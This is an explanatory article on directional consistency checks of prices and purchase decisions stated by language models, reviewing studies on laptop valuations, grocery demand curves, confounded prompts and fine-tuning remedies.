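# Directional checks on valuations stated by language models

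## What a directional check is

A directional check tests whether a language model's answer moves the expected way, or at least not the wrong way, when one part of the question changes. For example, suppose a model is asked the most it would pay for a laptop with 8 GB of memory, then the most it would pay for the same laptop with 16 GB, and it answers $700 and $850. A grader can't mark either figure right or wrong, because a laptop has no single correct worth to a buyer, but can still judge their order. If the model had answered $850 for 8 GB and $700 for 16 GB, at least one answer would be a mistake, and the grader could tell without knowing what the laptop is worth.

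Many of the questions people now ask language models are like this. Alexander and Kling (2026), in *Validity Without Ground Truth*, give as examples whether a ballot measure is worth its cost and which of several options suits a user. Researchers and firms also use models in place of survey respondents, and comparing the model's answers with those of real people is a weak substitute for an answer key, since the human answers are uncertain too. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, arrived at the same method out of concern for AI safety. When a model is better at a task than its examiners, they can't grade its individual decisions, but they can still notice when two decisions contradict each other.

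### The rule

Fluri and colleagues give a general rule: if inputs satisfy a relation P, the true answers must satisfy a relation Q, even if nobody knows those answers. The tester looks for inputs that satisfy P but for which the model's outputs violate Q. One of their examples is a football forecaster that gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the World Cup. It must also give Argentina at least a 50% chance of getting through the group stage, because a team must do that to win the cup. If it gives 40% instead, at least one of the two forecasts is wrong, but the check can't show which. One such violation proves that the model is inconsistent, but it is usually hard to prove that there are none.

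For valuations, P is dominance and Q is an inequality. Describe each option by its attributes, such as memory and storage, scaled so that more is better. Option x dominates option y if x is at least as good on every attribute and better on at least one. Write V(x) for the model's valuation of x, meaning its numerical judgment of what x is worth. The check is then:

if x dominates y, then V(x) ≥ V(y).

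A pair with V(x) < V(y) is a reversal. Where the model decides whether to buy instead of naming a sum, the matching rule concerns price. Write B(x, p) for the chance that it buys x at price p:

if p′ > p, then B(x, p′) ≤ B(x, p).

This is the first rule with price treated as another attribute, where lower is better, so a laptop at $900 dominates an identical one at $1,000.

Software engineers use the same definitions under other names. In *Testing Monotonicity of Machine Learning Models*, Sharma and Wehrheim (2020) call a model weakly monotone in a feature if raising that feature, with all the others held equal, never lowers the output. Their "group" version lets several features rise together, which covers dominance. Their toy example shows that a model can contain a reversal even when it perfectly fits data that has none. In a table of five bank customers, a longer contract never goes with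 a smaller loan, and a decision tree for granting loans gets all five customers right. Yet the tree grants a high loan to an applicant with a contract of length 9 and a medium loan to the same applicant with a contract of length 10.

### Which pairs make a test

Dominance doesn't order every pair. Take four laptops, with 8 or 16 GB of memory and 256 or 512 GB of storage. They form six pairs, and dominance orders five of them. The sixth compares a laptop with 16 GB of memory and the smaller drive to one with 8 GB and the larger drive. A buyer with thousands of photographs might pay more for the larger drive, while a buyer who keeps forty programs open might pay more for the extra memory. Some sensible buyer would agree with whatever the model answers, so this pair can't be used to test it. The share of untestable pairs grows quickly as attributes are added. Six attributes with two levels each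 give 64 designs and 2,016 pairs, of which dominance orders 665, about a third.

Designers of human choice surveys use both kinds of pair. In their ordinary questions, each option is better in some respect, because only a trade-off reveals how much of one thing a person would give up for another. They also include a dominated option to check the respondent. *Informing a target product profile for rapid tests* describes a survey of African healthcare workers about hepatitis B tests. The researchers added a seventh task to six ordinary ones. In the seventh, one test was better on all four attributes (price, speed and two measures of accuracy), and they classed respondents as "rational" or "non-rational" by that one answer. *Understanding the Impact of Different Modes of Information Provision on Preferences* describes a British survey about newborn screening, which used a pair in which one option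 was better or equal on every attribute as its check.

Dominance also requires agreement on which direction is better. It is safe to assume that buyers prefer more memory, but not that they prefer a larger screen, since some want a small machine. Ludwick and Hsiao (2026), in *SANE*, meet this problem in models that grade other texts. Extra relevant detail should lower a score for concision and may well raise a score for coverage, so no single expected direction fits both. An odd ordering might also be a preference rather than a mistake. Alexander and Kling address this by casting the model as an adviser to a household. People may value things as they like, but an adviser is wrong to put a lower figure on a policy that does everything another does and more.

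The condition "all else equal" is harder to meet in a prompt than it looks. Gui and Toubia (2023), in *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*, set each of 40 grocery-store products at eleven prices, from zero to twice the regular price, and had GPT-4o mini, a small model from OpenAI, fill in details that the prompt left blank. As the stated price rose, so did the price the shopper had paid last time, the price of a competing product and the number of days until the product expired. In an experiment on real people, a randomly chosen price cannot change what a customer paid last month. But the model makes up a simulated customer's past purchases, and it bases them on whatever the prompt mentions, including the price.

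The guess is reasonable, since expensive products do tend to have expensive rivals. But the experimenter meant to change one number and in effect changed other parts of the situation too. When the price rises, a more expensive rival makes the product look like a better buy, which pushes against the expected direction. A memory upgrade could also bring in unstated changes, if "64 GB" suggests a workstation with a better screen and graphics card. Those extras would push the valuation up, in the expected direction, and make the check easier to pass.

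### How a model produces a value

A language model writes in tokens, which are short pieces of text such as a word, part of a word or a few digits. At each step it computes a probability for every token that could come next, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. Because the picks can be random, one run may produce an answer of $850 and a second run on the same prompt may produce $799. Temperature is the setting that controls how random the picks are. At 0 the model takes the most likely token every time, and higher settings give less likely tokens a greater chance.

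V(x) is a summary that the experimenter chooses, often the mean or median of many draws, and B(x, p) is the share of draws in which the model's answer is to buy. Gui and Toubia took 50 draws at temperature 1 for every combination of product and price. The number of draws matters because two single draws can fall in the wrong order by chance. Fluri and colleagues note that averaging makes a randomized model more consistent, but add that nobody should trust a model with high-stakes decisions if randomness alone often makes it contradict itself.

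The direct way to elicit a value is to ask for an amount of money. *Efficient Budget Allocation for Large-Scale LLM-Enabled Virtual Screening* (2024) tested whether better laptops get higher figures. It prompted for the maximum price a customer would pay, as one number with no description. That maximum is the willingness to pay (WTP), the most that a person, or a model answering for one, would pay for a good or a feature.

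The other way is to infer the value from choices. Gui and Toubia name a price and ask the model to answer "purchase" or "not purchase". Repeating this over many prices gives a demand curve, the share of "purchase" answers at each price. Alexander and Kling have the model vote yes or no on water-quality policies at ten levels of annual tax, from $20 to $3,000, and define its WTP as the first tax at which fewer than half the votes are yes. For options that differ on several attributes at once, *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026) fits multinomial logit models, which give each attribute a weight so that the weighted totals best account for the choices. Dividing an attribute's weight by the weight on price and reversing the sign gives a WTP, the rise in price that would just cancel the attribute's benefit.

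The two methods can disagree widely. When Alexander and Kling asked for a maximum tax, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, gave median answers between $575 and $1,650 a year, depending on the policy. When they used the vote, for a household with a lower income, it answered yes at $3,000 in every draw. Economists who survey people have long distrusted the open question. In *Report of the NOAA Panel on Contingent Valuation*, Arrow, Solow and colleagues (1993) expected it to produce "erratic and biased" answers and recommended a vote instead. They reasoned that people rarely put a dollar value on a public good in daily life, and that respondents can name a large sum to make a point without having to pay it.

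### Monotone and sensitive

A model that answers $1,000 to every laptop question, whatever the specification, passes every check under the rule above, because "at least" allows equal values. The definitions of Sharma and Wehrheim also allow them. Such a model is monotone, meaning that it never moves in the wrong direction (V(x) ≥ V(y)), but it is not sensitive, which would require it to move in the right direction (V(x) > V(y)).

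Haiku 4.5 behaved like the constant model in the first round of votes, answering yes in all 600 draws, at every tax, for a household earning $75,000 a year. Its demand curve is flat, with no reversals. Alexander and Kling count this as failing their most basic test, which requires the share of yes votes to fall as the tax rises.

Demanding sensitivity requires a further premise, that the extra ought to be worth something to the buyer in question. Someone who uses a laptop only to write letters may have no use for memory beyond 16 GB, so it would be sensible for them to value 32 and 64 GB equally. A flat response is a fault only when that premise holds, whereas a reversal in a properly built pair is a fault for any buyer who agrees on which way is better. But it would be absurd to rank the constant model above one that follows the specifications closely and reverses on one pair in twenty,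 as a tester who counts only reversals will do. A useful report therefore needs to give both how often the answers reversed and how far they moved.

### Where the idea comes from

Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998), in *Metamorphic Testing*, describe a way to test software whose output is hard to check. Their example is a program that finds the shortest route from x to y in a large network. It returns a route of length p, and it is hard to tell whether a shorter one exists. But if every link runs both ways, the shortest route from y to x must also have length p. For any stop along the route, the shortest distance from x to the stop plus the shortest distance from the stop to y must also equal p. If either relation fails, the program has a bug. Chen and colleagues built new tests from the results of tests that had found no error, which testers usually set aside.

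They contributed a way to test without an oracle, the field's term for any source of the right answer. Terragni (2026), in *From Untestable to Testable*, describes it as asking how the output should change when the input changes, instead of what the output should be. Terragni's group has since run about 560,000 such tests on three language models, with an average failure rate of 18%.

Most of the relations in the 1998 report call for a particular result or an unchanged one. Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, made direction a separate category. They built CheckList, a method and toolkit for testing language software, and credited metamorphic testing as the inspiration for two of its test types, including the directional expectation test. If a tester adds "You are lame." to a tweet addressed to an airline, a program that scores sentiment should not rate the tweet as more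 positive than before. The tweets don't need labels, so a tester can use any number of them. Google's commercial sentiment service failed 34.6% of the tests that added a negative phrase, Amazon's failed 5% and Microsoft's failed under 1%.

A case failed only if the score rose by more than 0.1, so a score that stayed the same or moved slightly in the wrong direction passed. Ludwick and Hsiao allow a similar margin when they test models that grade toxicity. Making a text more toxic must not lower its score by more than ε, which allows for random noise.

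The application to money is older than both and already included the demand for sensitivity. Arrow and colleagues, a panel of six, advised the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration on whether surveys could measure in dollars the loss an oil spill causes people who never visit the place it damages. No market records what such people would pay. The panel wrote that, with nothing outside the survey to confirm the answers, "some form of internal consistency is the least we would need".

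A study of migratory birds troubled the panel. On average, respondents would pay as much to save 2,000 birds from oil-filled ponds as to save 20,000 or 200,000. These answers contain no reversal, but a person who still wants more of a good thing should usually pay somewhat more to get it. Each further bird may well be worth less than the last, yet the panel found it hard to see how a consistent person could value the first 2,000 birds at a substantial sum and the next 198,000 at nothing. Critics of such surveys argued that people were paying for the "warm glow" of supporting a good cause, which doesn't depend on the number of birds.

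Defenders said the programs may have looked much alike because the questionnaire described 2,000 birds as "much less than 1%" of the population and 200,000 as "about 2%". The panel accepted that this could have happened, but still listed inadequate responsiveness to the scope of the damage among the faults that make a survey's findings unreliable. Economists now check for this fault with scope tests, in which they vary the amount of the good on offer and see whether the stated value changes with it.

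## Raising the specification and asking for a price

A scope test can be as simple as describing a better product and asking again what it is worth. Zaile Li, Weiwei Fan and Jeff Hong ran one on laptops in *Efficient Budget Allocation for Large-Scale LLM-Enabled Virtual Screening*. They wanted a cheap way to pick promising designs out of thousands before a firm pays to survey real customers, so they proposed having a language model price each design. They chose willingness to pay partly because they could judge the answers by whether a better laptop got a strictly higher figure, as it should.

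### Seven laptops

Li, Fan and Hong used the 3-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2, an open model that Meta released in September 2024, which could run on their own server. In a system message, the standing instruction placed before a question, they gave the model the role of a customer picked at random while shopping for laptops. They then asked for the most the customer would pay for a Lenovo laptop with a given processor, memory and drive. They didn't specify the customer's income or what the laptop was for. Each prompt described only one laptop, so the model couldn't put the prices in the right order by comparing two descriptions.

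They took 4,000 draws at temperature 1 for each of seven designs and averaged them. When an answer contained no price, they discarded it and asked again. They also dropped the rare answers above $6,000, which matters for an average: a single answer of $400,000 would raise a mean of 4,000 draws by about $100. These are the results, with the rise at each step worked out from the means:

| Design | Processor | Memory | Storage | Mean valuation | Rise from the design above |
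|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Intel Core i5 | 8 GB | 256 GB | $790 | |
| 2 | Intel Core i7 | 8 GB | 256 GB | $902 | $112 |
| 3 | Intel Core i9 | 8 GB | 256 GB | $1,070 | $168 |
| 4 | Intel Core i9 | 16 GB | 256 GB | $1,243 | $173 |
| 5 | Intel Core i9 | 32 GB | 256 GB | $1,456 | $213 |
| 6 | Intel Core i9 | 64 GB | 256 GB | $1,699 | $243 |
| 7 | Intel Core i9 | 64 GB | 512 GB | $1,800 | $101 |

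The mean answer rises at every step, by at least $101. If the specifications had no effect on the answers, the seven means would have a 1 in 5,040 chance of falling in this order, so luck is a poor explanation.

Memory accounts for $629 of the total rise of $1,010. It added $21.63 per gigabyte from 8 to 16 GB, $13.31 from 16 to 32 GB, and $7.59 from 32 to 64 GB. This decline makes sense for a buyer who has less use for each additional gigabyte, but it is slow enough that every doubling of memory raised the valuation by 16% or 17%. Li, Fan and Hong say that readers who know the laptop market may find these increases higher than expected, and that a larger model might give more accurate figures. They also say the valuations fit realistic Lenovo prices, but they print no prices for comparison. The correct order of the valuations doesn't show that they are realistic, because the order would be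 the same if every figure were twice as high.

The seven designs form a single chain, in which each laptop differs from the one above it in one attribute, and this limits what the test covers. The processor improves only while memory is at 8 GB, memory grows only in laptops with the best processor, and the larger drive appears only in the top laptop. The test therefore doesn't show whether the model would pay more for extra memory in an i5 laptop, or for a larger drive in a laptop with 8 GB. Three processors, four memory sizes and two drives make 24 possible laptops, or 276 pairs, and dominance ranks one laptop above the other in 156 of them. The chain includes 21 of those 156 pairs, and their rankings all follow from the six steps in the table.

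Li, Fan and Hong report the order of the means only for the original seven laptops, but they had the data for a much larger check. For the next part of their study, they collected 4,000 valuations of each laptop in sets of 36, 360, 1,080 and 3,240. Even in the smallest set, dominance determines the order of 180 pairs without ranking any Intel processor against an AMD one.

Each upgrade in the table also puts a larger number in the prompt, whether the change is from i5 to i7 or from 8 GB to 16 GB. A model that gave higher prices for larger numbers would produce the same order regardless of what the parts do. Varying an attribute where less is better, such as weight, would help distinguish a response to larger numbers from a response to better specifications.

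### Asking for the best ten instead

Another result in the same study appears to contradict this. Li, Fan and Hong gave the model a list of laptops and asked it to name the ten for which it would pay the most, in order. The best of the three wordings they tried had a success rate of 0.000 with lists of 36, 360, 1,080 and 3,240 laptops.

They scored these lists against the model's own valuations. They averaged the 4,000 stated prices for each laptop and ranked the laptops by that average. A list counted as good only if every laptop on it had an average no more than $30 below that of the tenth-ranked laptop. The scoring used no market prices or human judgments. So the zeros show that the same model gave different answers when asked in two ways, but not which answers were closer to what customers would pay.

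Li, Fan and Hong contrast the zeros with their own method, which samples prices one laptop at a time and takes more draws for the laptops that are doing well. With an average of 400 draws per laptop, it found a good ten 97.6% of the time in the set of 36 and every time in the larger sets. But the method uses the same stated prices that define the right answer, so the comparison was bound to favor it. They conclude that language models may not yet be reliable at choosing the best designs directly. It is safer to conclude only that the choices don't match the stated prices.

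The scoring is also very strict, since a list with nine good laptops and one bad one fails just as a list of the ten worst would. The format of the question may have caused some of the failures. Two of the three wordings illustrated the answer format with the numbers 1 to 10 in order, and laptop 1 was a basic i5 machine. A small language model could easily copy that example and so include laptop 1. Li, Fan and Hong report success rates but not the lists themselves, so this remains a guess.

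A fairer comparison is in their appendix, where they used three wordings to ask for only the best laptop. The first put the question before the list of laptops, the second put it after, and the third replaced the list with a menu of parts from which the model had to assemble the laptop. An answer counted as correct if the laptop's mean valuation was within $30 of the highest.

| Number of laptops | Question first | List first | Menu of parts |
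|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 20% | 20% | 9.5% |
| 12 | 34% | 37% | 22% |
| 18 | 10% | 67% | 8% |
| 36 | 4% | 7% | 12% |
| 360 | 0% | 0% | 0.2% |

With 18 laptops, moving the question from before the list to after it raised the success rate from 10% to 67%. With six laptops, the best result was 20%, and a random guess would pick any particular laptop 17% of the time.

The three smallest problems are better evidence about direction than the lists of ten. They contain only Intel laptops, and in each problem one laptop has the best of everything, so we can tell it is the right pick without any valuations. If the model's mean valuations also put this laptop first, as they did among the seven, then the success rates are an upper limit on how often the model named it. On that assumption, the model failed to name the best of six laptops at least 80% of the time. That is a directional failure, even though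 the same model put seven laptops in perfect order when it priced them one by one.

### A Surface laptop, a glass of wine and a can of soda

Li, Fan and Hong borrowed their system message from a marketing project that began in 2023. *Using LLMs for Market Research* (Brand, Israeli and Ngwe, 2025) describes asking directly for the highest price a customer would pay for several products, with 1,000 draws for each. *Using GPT for Market Research* (Israeli, Brand and Ngwe, 2023), a set of slides, gives the original wording. A customer with an income of $70,000 is shopping for laptops and sees a Surface Laptop 3 with an i5 processor, 8 GB of memory and a 128 GB drive. The prompt asks for the maximum price and ends with a dollar sign, and the model continues from there. The model was OpenAI's text-davinci-003, which the team was using in March 2023.

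The median answer for the laptop was $1,000, close to its market price. The median for a glass of wine in a restaurant was $15, six times the $2.50 for a glass of soda. Values were higher for a bottle of wine than for a glass, and lower for a can of soda in a supermarket than for a soda in a restaurant.

Only the comparison between the bottle and the glass is strictly a directional check. A bottle holds several glasses, so it should be worth at least as much as a glass in the same restaurant. Wine and soda are different goods, and a person who doesn't drink alcohol could reasonably value the soda more. The two sodas differ in both container and place. Most people would expect the restaurant soda to be valued higher, but largely because restaurants charge more.

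Brand and colleagues raise a similar concern about the method as a whole, which is that the answers may reflect the distribution of listed prices instead of what consumers would be willing to pay. A laptop listed at $1,000 may sell to one shopper who would have paid $1,400 and not to another who would have paid only $600, and the listed price shows neither limit. A model learns from text, and product pages and reviews contain many listed prices. One of the sample answers on the slides, "1,249.99", looks like a retail price and would be an odd limit for a person to set.

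The same worry applies to the seven Lenovo laptops. Manufacturers charge more for better processors and more memory, so a model that repeated typical prices would put the seven in the right order. The pass would still be valid, because the rule concerns only the order, but it would be evidence that the model's answers reflect how prices rise with specifications, not that they reflect what the specifications are worth to a buyer. One way to separate the two would be to describe a customer who only writes letters. That customer would pay as much as anyone else for 64 GB of memory but should get almost no extra value from it.

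Brand and colleagues responded by switching from whole products to single features, because a page selling toothpaste gives the price of the tube but rarely what its fluoride is worth. This helps less with laptops, because many manufacturers list a price for each memory upgrade.

They first tried the direct question on features too. They described two tubes of Colgate, one without fluoride and one with it, and asked how much more the customer would pay for the second. The median answer was $1.00 and the mean was $1.20. This can't serve as a directional check, because the question already assumes that the customer would pay more for fluoride. The laptop test avoided this problem by asking about each design separately.

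The other reason Brand and colleagues gave up direct questions was that such questions are widely distrusted in surveys of people. They treat the model as a simulator of human answers, so they expected choice questions, which work better on people, to work better on the model too.

Their pilot results support switching from direct questions to choices for fluoride but not for aluminum-free deodorant. Choices by text-davinci-003 implied a value of $3.40 for fluoride, close to the $3.27 that Fong, Guo and Rao found in a survey of real shoppers. The direct answers had been far too low. For the deodorant, the survey figure was $1.97 and the choices implied $0.91. The direct question had produced a median of $1.00 and a mean of $1.30, both somewhat closer to the survey figure.

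Small changes of wording also affected the direct answers. The model answered in whole dollars when the prompt asked for an amount in dollars, and included cents only when asked for dollars and cents. Rounding hardly matters for a laptop, but for a $2.50 soda it could make two different valuations look equal, and the model would then fail a sensitivity test because of the prompt's wording.

Brand, Israeli and Ngwe have since become more cautious about what language models can do here, however the question is asked. In their October 2025 abstract, they called the estimates "realistic and comparable to estimates from human studies". In the April 2026 revision, they described them as sometimes comparable, but "often inaccurate and in some cases wrong-signed".

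### Newer work on stated prices

The models in both experiments are old. Text-davinci-003 was in use in early 2023, and the 3-billion-parameter Llama was small even when it came out. Later studies have tested newer models on price questions, but they have mostly measured how close the answers are to a known price, or whether the answers to different questions agree.

In *A Monte-Carlo Sampling Framework For Reliable Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Wadi and Fredette (2025) asked 16 models from OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic what they would pay for six products on Amazon, including paper towels and a docking station, and took 100 draws for each condition. Nearly all the answers fell within the range of prices that Amazon showed for that kind of product, and larger and newer models generally came closer to the list price. Wadi and Fredette count this as greater accuracy. Anyone worried that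 models just repeat listed prices would see it as a reason for more concern, because real customers would have many different limits, some well above the list price and some well below. Two Llama 4 models gave practically the same figure in every draw for several of the products, which is consistent with repeating a list price.

Actual house prices are on record, so they can show how far off a model's price levels are. *On the Performance of LLMs for Real Estate Appraisal* (2025) tested the same small Llama as the laptop study, along with a larger Llama and GPT-4o mini, and reports that the small Llama was usually the weakest of the three. Even with ten comparable properties in the prompt, its estimates were off by an average of 30% in King County in the United States, 34% in Barcelona, 41% in Beijing and 45% in Flanders. In all four places, a simple calculation from ten similar properties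 did better. GPT-4o mini's average error was 19% in King County and 18% in Barcelona. The study didn't change one feature of a house at a time, so it doesn't show whether the small Llama would at least have valued a house more highly with three bedrooms than with two.

The most recent of these studies takes up the disagreement between formats. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, put two kinds of question to six models about flights, apartments and hotel rooms. One asks for the maximum price of a single item. The other presents two items with prices and asks how much the second price would have to change for the customer to be indifferent between them. Write M(x) and M(y) for the average maximum prices of items x and y, and p and q for their listed prices. If both questions measure the same underlying values, the average answer to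 the second question should be:

[M(y) − q] − [M(x) − p].

For example, Llama valued the i9 laptop at $1,070 with 8 GB of memory and at $1,243 with 16 GB. If both sell for $1,000, the price of the 16 GB laptop should have to rise by $173 before the customer stops preferring it. An answer of $60 would pass a directional check, because it still favors the laptop with more memory, but it would fail this check because it is $113 too low.

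Ford and colleagues also compared the direct answer for two offers with the sum of the answers along a path through other offers. They found large inconsistencies, especially between the two kinds of question. These were gaps between averages, so they were not just random variation in single answers. They conclude that no single set of values can reproduce a model's answers. A figure such as Llama's $173 for the extra memory may therefore depend on the kind of question, and a firm that asked the other kind could get a different figure.

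None of these studies tested a current model by raising a specification step by step and asking for a price each time, so the test with seven Lenovo laptops remains the clearest of that kind, though it used a language model that is now two years old. Alexander and Kling tested 2026 models on options that deliver more of a good, but scored the models mainly on yes-or-no votes at a stated cost.

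## Raising the price and counting purchases

Instead of asking the model for a price, a tester can state one, ask whether the customer buys, and check that demand falls as the price rises. The test relies on the law of demand, under which people buy less of a thing when it costs more and nothing else changes. This is one of the least disputed rules in economics, so a model that breaks it seems at first to have failed badly.

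### The first demand curves

In 2023, Israeli and colleagues reported that OpenAI's text-davinci-003 passed this check. They reused the Surface laptop and the customer with an income of $70,000 from their question about maximum prices, but stated a price between $750 and $1,250 and asked whether the customer had bought a laptop. The model replied in a sentence or two, with the customer praising the processor and the screen size in one reply and calling the laptop "a bit too expensive for my budget" in another. Across hundreds of replies, the share of purchases generally fell as the price rose.

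Two further versions added a competing product. The Surface was offered alongside a MacBook Air at $999, and a tube of Colgate at $2 to $6 alongside a tube of Crest at $4. Demand again fell as the price rose. The model also tended to choose whichever option came first, which was always the product with the changing price. This probably inflated that product's share, but a bias of the same strength at every price wouldn't change the direction of the demand curve.

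In slides from May 2024, Israeli and colleagues added that the result had replicated with GPT-3.5 Turbo. They also listed work by Gui and Toubia among the evidence that the approach has limits.

### Forty grocery products

Gui and Toubia gave the same test to GPT-4o mini and to people, using 40 top-selling grocery products such as Coca-Cola, Doritos, Tylenol and AA batteries. They asked the model about each product 50 times at each of the eleven prices, from zero to twice the regular price, and collected 22,000 answers. They also surveyed 1,000 people chosen to represent the US population and excluded nine who failed attention checks. Each person considered all 40 products, each at a random price.

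The people bought less as the price rose. The model's purchases, averaged over the 40 products, first rose with the price and then fell, giving an inverted-U demand curve. The curve kept this shape when Gui and Toubia left out the zero price, so an odd response to free groceries, which are unusual in a store, can't be the only cause. Chance is also an unlikely explanation, because the average at each price rests on 2,000 draws and random variation should move it by only about one percentage point.

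For a single product, 50 draws leave a typical error of up to seven percentage points, which is enough to produce small reversals by chance. *From Model Choice to Model Belief* (Sun and Zhang, 2025) proposes reading the probabilities that the model assigns to the possible answers instead of counting its answers. In the paper's demand experiment, this method produced an equally good estimate with about a twentieth of the computation.

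The inverted U doesn't necessarily contradict the curves from 2023. The laptop prices stayed within 25% of $1,000, and a curve that rises and then falls will seem only to fall if all the tested prices are above its peak. The earlier study also used a different model and stated the customer's income and, in two of its versions, a rival's price. Neither study shows which of these differences mattered.

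### What else changed with the price

Gui and Toubia blame the details that the model fills in for itself. As noted earlier, a higher price on the shelf also brought a higher past price, a dearer rival and a later expiry date, and these guesses could bend the demand curve. At a low price, the model's customer faces a cheap rival and remembers a low price, so the product no longer looks like a bargain. It may also be about to expire, which is a reason to refuse it. Gui and Toubia express the problem with a simplified straight-line model:

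Y = βD + U.

Here Y is purchases, D is the price, β is the true effect of the price and U stands for everything else that influences the purchase. A tester who sees only prices and purchases will estimate the slope as:

b = β + Cov(U, D)/Var(D).

The last term measures how much the other influences change with each extra dollar of price. In a proper experiment it is zero. Suppose each extra dollar by itself cuts purchases by 5 percentage points, but also leads the model to make assumptions, such as a more expensive rival or a fresher product, that raise purchases by 7 points. The tester will then see purchases rise by 2 points per dollar, even though the simulated customer dislikes paying more.

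This explanation fits the curve, but it is hard to say how much of the curve it accounts for. The model fills in an expiry date when asked, but that doesn't prove it relied on one when deciding whether to buy. An expiry date should also hardly matter for batteries or paper towels, which were among the 40 products.

The problem extends beyond prices. In *The Illusion of Intervention*, Lin, Yun and colleagues (2026) found that simulated users also changed when they met different versions of an AI assistant, across several families of models. They check for this by asking about something the experiment cannot have altered, such as the user's race, and comparing the answers between conditions. They add up the absolute differences in the share giving each answer and halve the total. If 50% of simulated shoppers are homeowners when a product costs $4 and 70% are when it costs $8, the result is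 0.2. A real experiment can't turn renters into homeowners, so a large figure means the two groups of simulated shoppers are different people. Random draws alone will keep the result above zero, so a small figure is weak evidence that the groups differ.

### "Set to" and "happens to be"

Gui and Toubia argue that the prompt contains two questions: what the customer does when somebody sets the price to $4 and changes nothing else, and what the customer does when the price happens to be $4 and other conditions are whatever they tend to be at that price.

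Statisticians write the probability of a purchase given the price as P(Y | D), and the probability when someone sets the price from outside as P(Y | do(D)). The two can move in opposite directions as the price rises. Hotels charge more in the busy season, so they are more likely to be full on nights when rooms are expensive. But if a manager doubled the price on a quiet Tuesday, fewer people would book.

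A language model learns mostly from text about a world where prices move together with many other things. It would therefore be unsurprising if a model assumed that other things had changed too when the tester meant to change only the price. Gui and Toubia prove that a better model can't fully solve this, because if a tester uses the same prompt for two questions with different correct answers, any answer that is right for one is wrong for the other.

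The proof is sound, but it allows for a model that always takes the "set to" reading. Such a model would pass every price test and would be wrong only when someone meant the other question. So the inverted U shows that GPT-4o mini didn't reliably take the reading the experimenters intended, but it doesn't show that the model would have gotten the slope wrong if they had made that reading clear.

### When a low price is a bad sign

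People might also buy more of a product at a higher price because they take the price as a sign of quality. In *Price as an Indicator of Quality* (1979, first published in 1966), Gabor and Granger distinguish two things a buyer can learn from a price: what the product will cost and how good it is likely to be. They complain that economists treat the second as an anomaly.

Müller (2006), in *Der Preis als Qualitätsindikator*, describes the survey behind their article, which they ran in and around Nottingham, England, in 1963. The method was much like Gui and Toubia's. Interviewers asked respondents to imagine that they had found nylon stockings in the shade and quality they wanted, and then asked "would you take them if the price were" one amount, and then another. Some refused a price because it was too high and others because it was too low. If L(p) is the percentage who find price p too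 cheap and H(p) the percentage who find it too expensive, the percentage who buy is:

B(p) = 100 − L(p) − H(p).

As the price rises, L falls and H grows. Half of the respondents buy at the price where L and H are both 25%, and fewer buy at higher or lower prices. Plotted against price, purchases form an inverted U, the same shape that looked like a malfunction in GPT-4o mini. People doubted cheap stockings even though they had been told in the question that the quality was right.

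An invented expiry date changes the product on offer, so the comparison no longer holds everything else equal. A shopper who distrusts a low price, however, is responding to the price itself, and would do so even if an experimenter had picked it at random. For such a shopper, raising the price can increase purchases over part of the range, so the expected direction is wrong.

This doesn't justify the model's answers, though. Gui and Toubia's human respondents saw the same 40 products, and their purchases fell steadily as prices rose. Most of the products were familiar brands, such as Coca-Cola, that people can judge without knowing the price. The Nottingham survey may also have exaggerated the effect. After a first refusal, the interviewer asked whether the price was too expensive or too cheap, and Müller points out that this suggests to people that a price can be too cheap.

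### Attempts to hold everything else constant

The obvious remedy is to state the missing facts. Gui and Toubia had the model invent 500 customers for each product with the price left blank, so that the price couldn't influence who they were. Then they varied the price while keeping each customer's age, income, occupation and other details fixed. This improved the demand curve but didn't fully solve the problem.

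For Coca-Cola, Gui and Toubia also fixed the price of a rival at $8.26, Coke's own regular price. The demand curve became a step, with the simulated customers buying Coke when it cost no more than the rival and refusing it when it cost more. Gui and Toubia call this implausible, since many real shoppers never look at the rival's price and some prefer Coke. They blame focalism, the tendency to give too much weight to whatever a question mentions. The step would still pass a directional check, because demand never rises as the price goes up, even though the curve is a poor guide to how people shop.

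More detail can also make the simulation worse. Gui and Toubia took a panel of real people who had answered the same price questions and described them to the model at twelve increasing levels of detail. They measured the mean absolute error, which is the gap between the model's purchase rate and the people's for each product and price, averaged over all of them. With 14 demographic facts, the error was 0.225, or 22.5 percentage points. Adding one score for how easily a person spends money cut it to 0.097. As more facts were added, the error mostly rose, reaching 0.203 with 25 facts, then fell slightly to 0.193 with 30.

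Gui and Toubia suggest focalism as the explanation here too. But they added the facts in only one order, so the problem might be which facts they added, not how many. Lin and colleagues similarly found that details closely related to the treatment and the outcome reduced the bias, while less relevant ones had mixed effects and sometimes increased it. A score for how easily someone spends money is among the personal details most relevant to a purchase.

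Gui and Toubia prefer to tell the model about the experiment. In their revised system message, they explain that a survey draws the product's price at random from a stated range, and that the customer sees only one price and doesn't know this. For GPT-4o mini, the error fell from 0.532 to 0.397. Every GPT model they tried improved, by 1% to more than 60%.

Even the better figure is poor, and the original prompt did worse than a model that bought exactly half the time regardless of product or price, whose error could never exceed 0.5. Besides mentioning randomization, the new message asked the model to act as an expert predicting customers' behavior instead of as a customer, and it gave a price range whose midpoint is the regular price. Either of these changes might have helped without any mention of randomization.

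They obtained much larger gains from fine-tuning, which here means training the model further on answers from the human survey. They trained on three groups of products and tested on a fourth, such as beverages, so that the model couldn't simply repeat what it had seen. In some runs they mixed in 10,000 Amazon purchases, which are misleading because they don't record decisions not to buy. The table gives the errors. "Described" means that the prompt explained the experiment.

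| Training data | Prompts in training | Error, not described in test | Error, described in test |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 0.532 | 0.397 |
| Survey | Not described | 0.134 | 0.128 |
| Survey | Described | 0.130 | 0.113 |
| Survey and Amazon | Not described | 0.233 | 0.126 |
| Survey and Amazon | Described | 0.145 | 0.120 |

Most of the improvement comes from the survey data. Training on them without describing the experiment lowers the error to 0.134, and describing it at both the training and test stages lowers the error only slightly more, to 0.113. The description matters more when the training data are misleading. The Amazon purchases raise the error from 0.134 to 0.233 when no prompt mentions the experiment, but a description at the test stage alone lowers it to 0.126.

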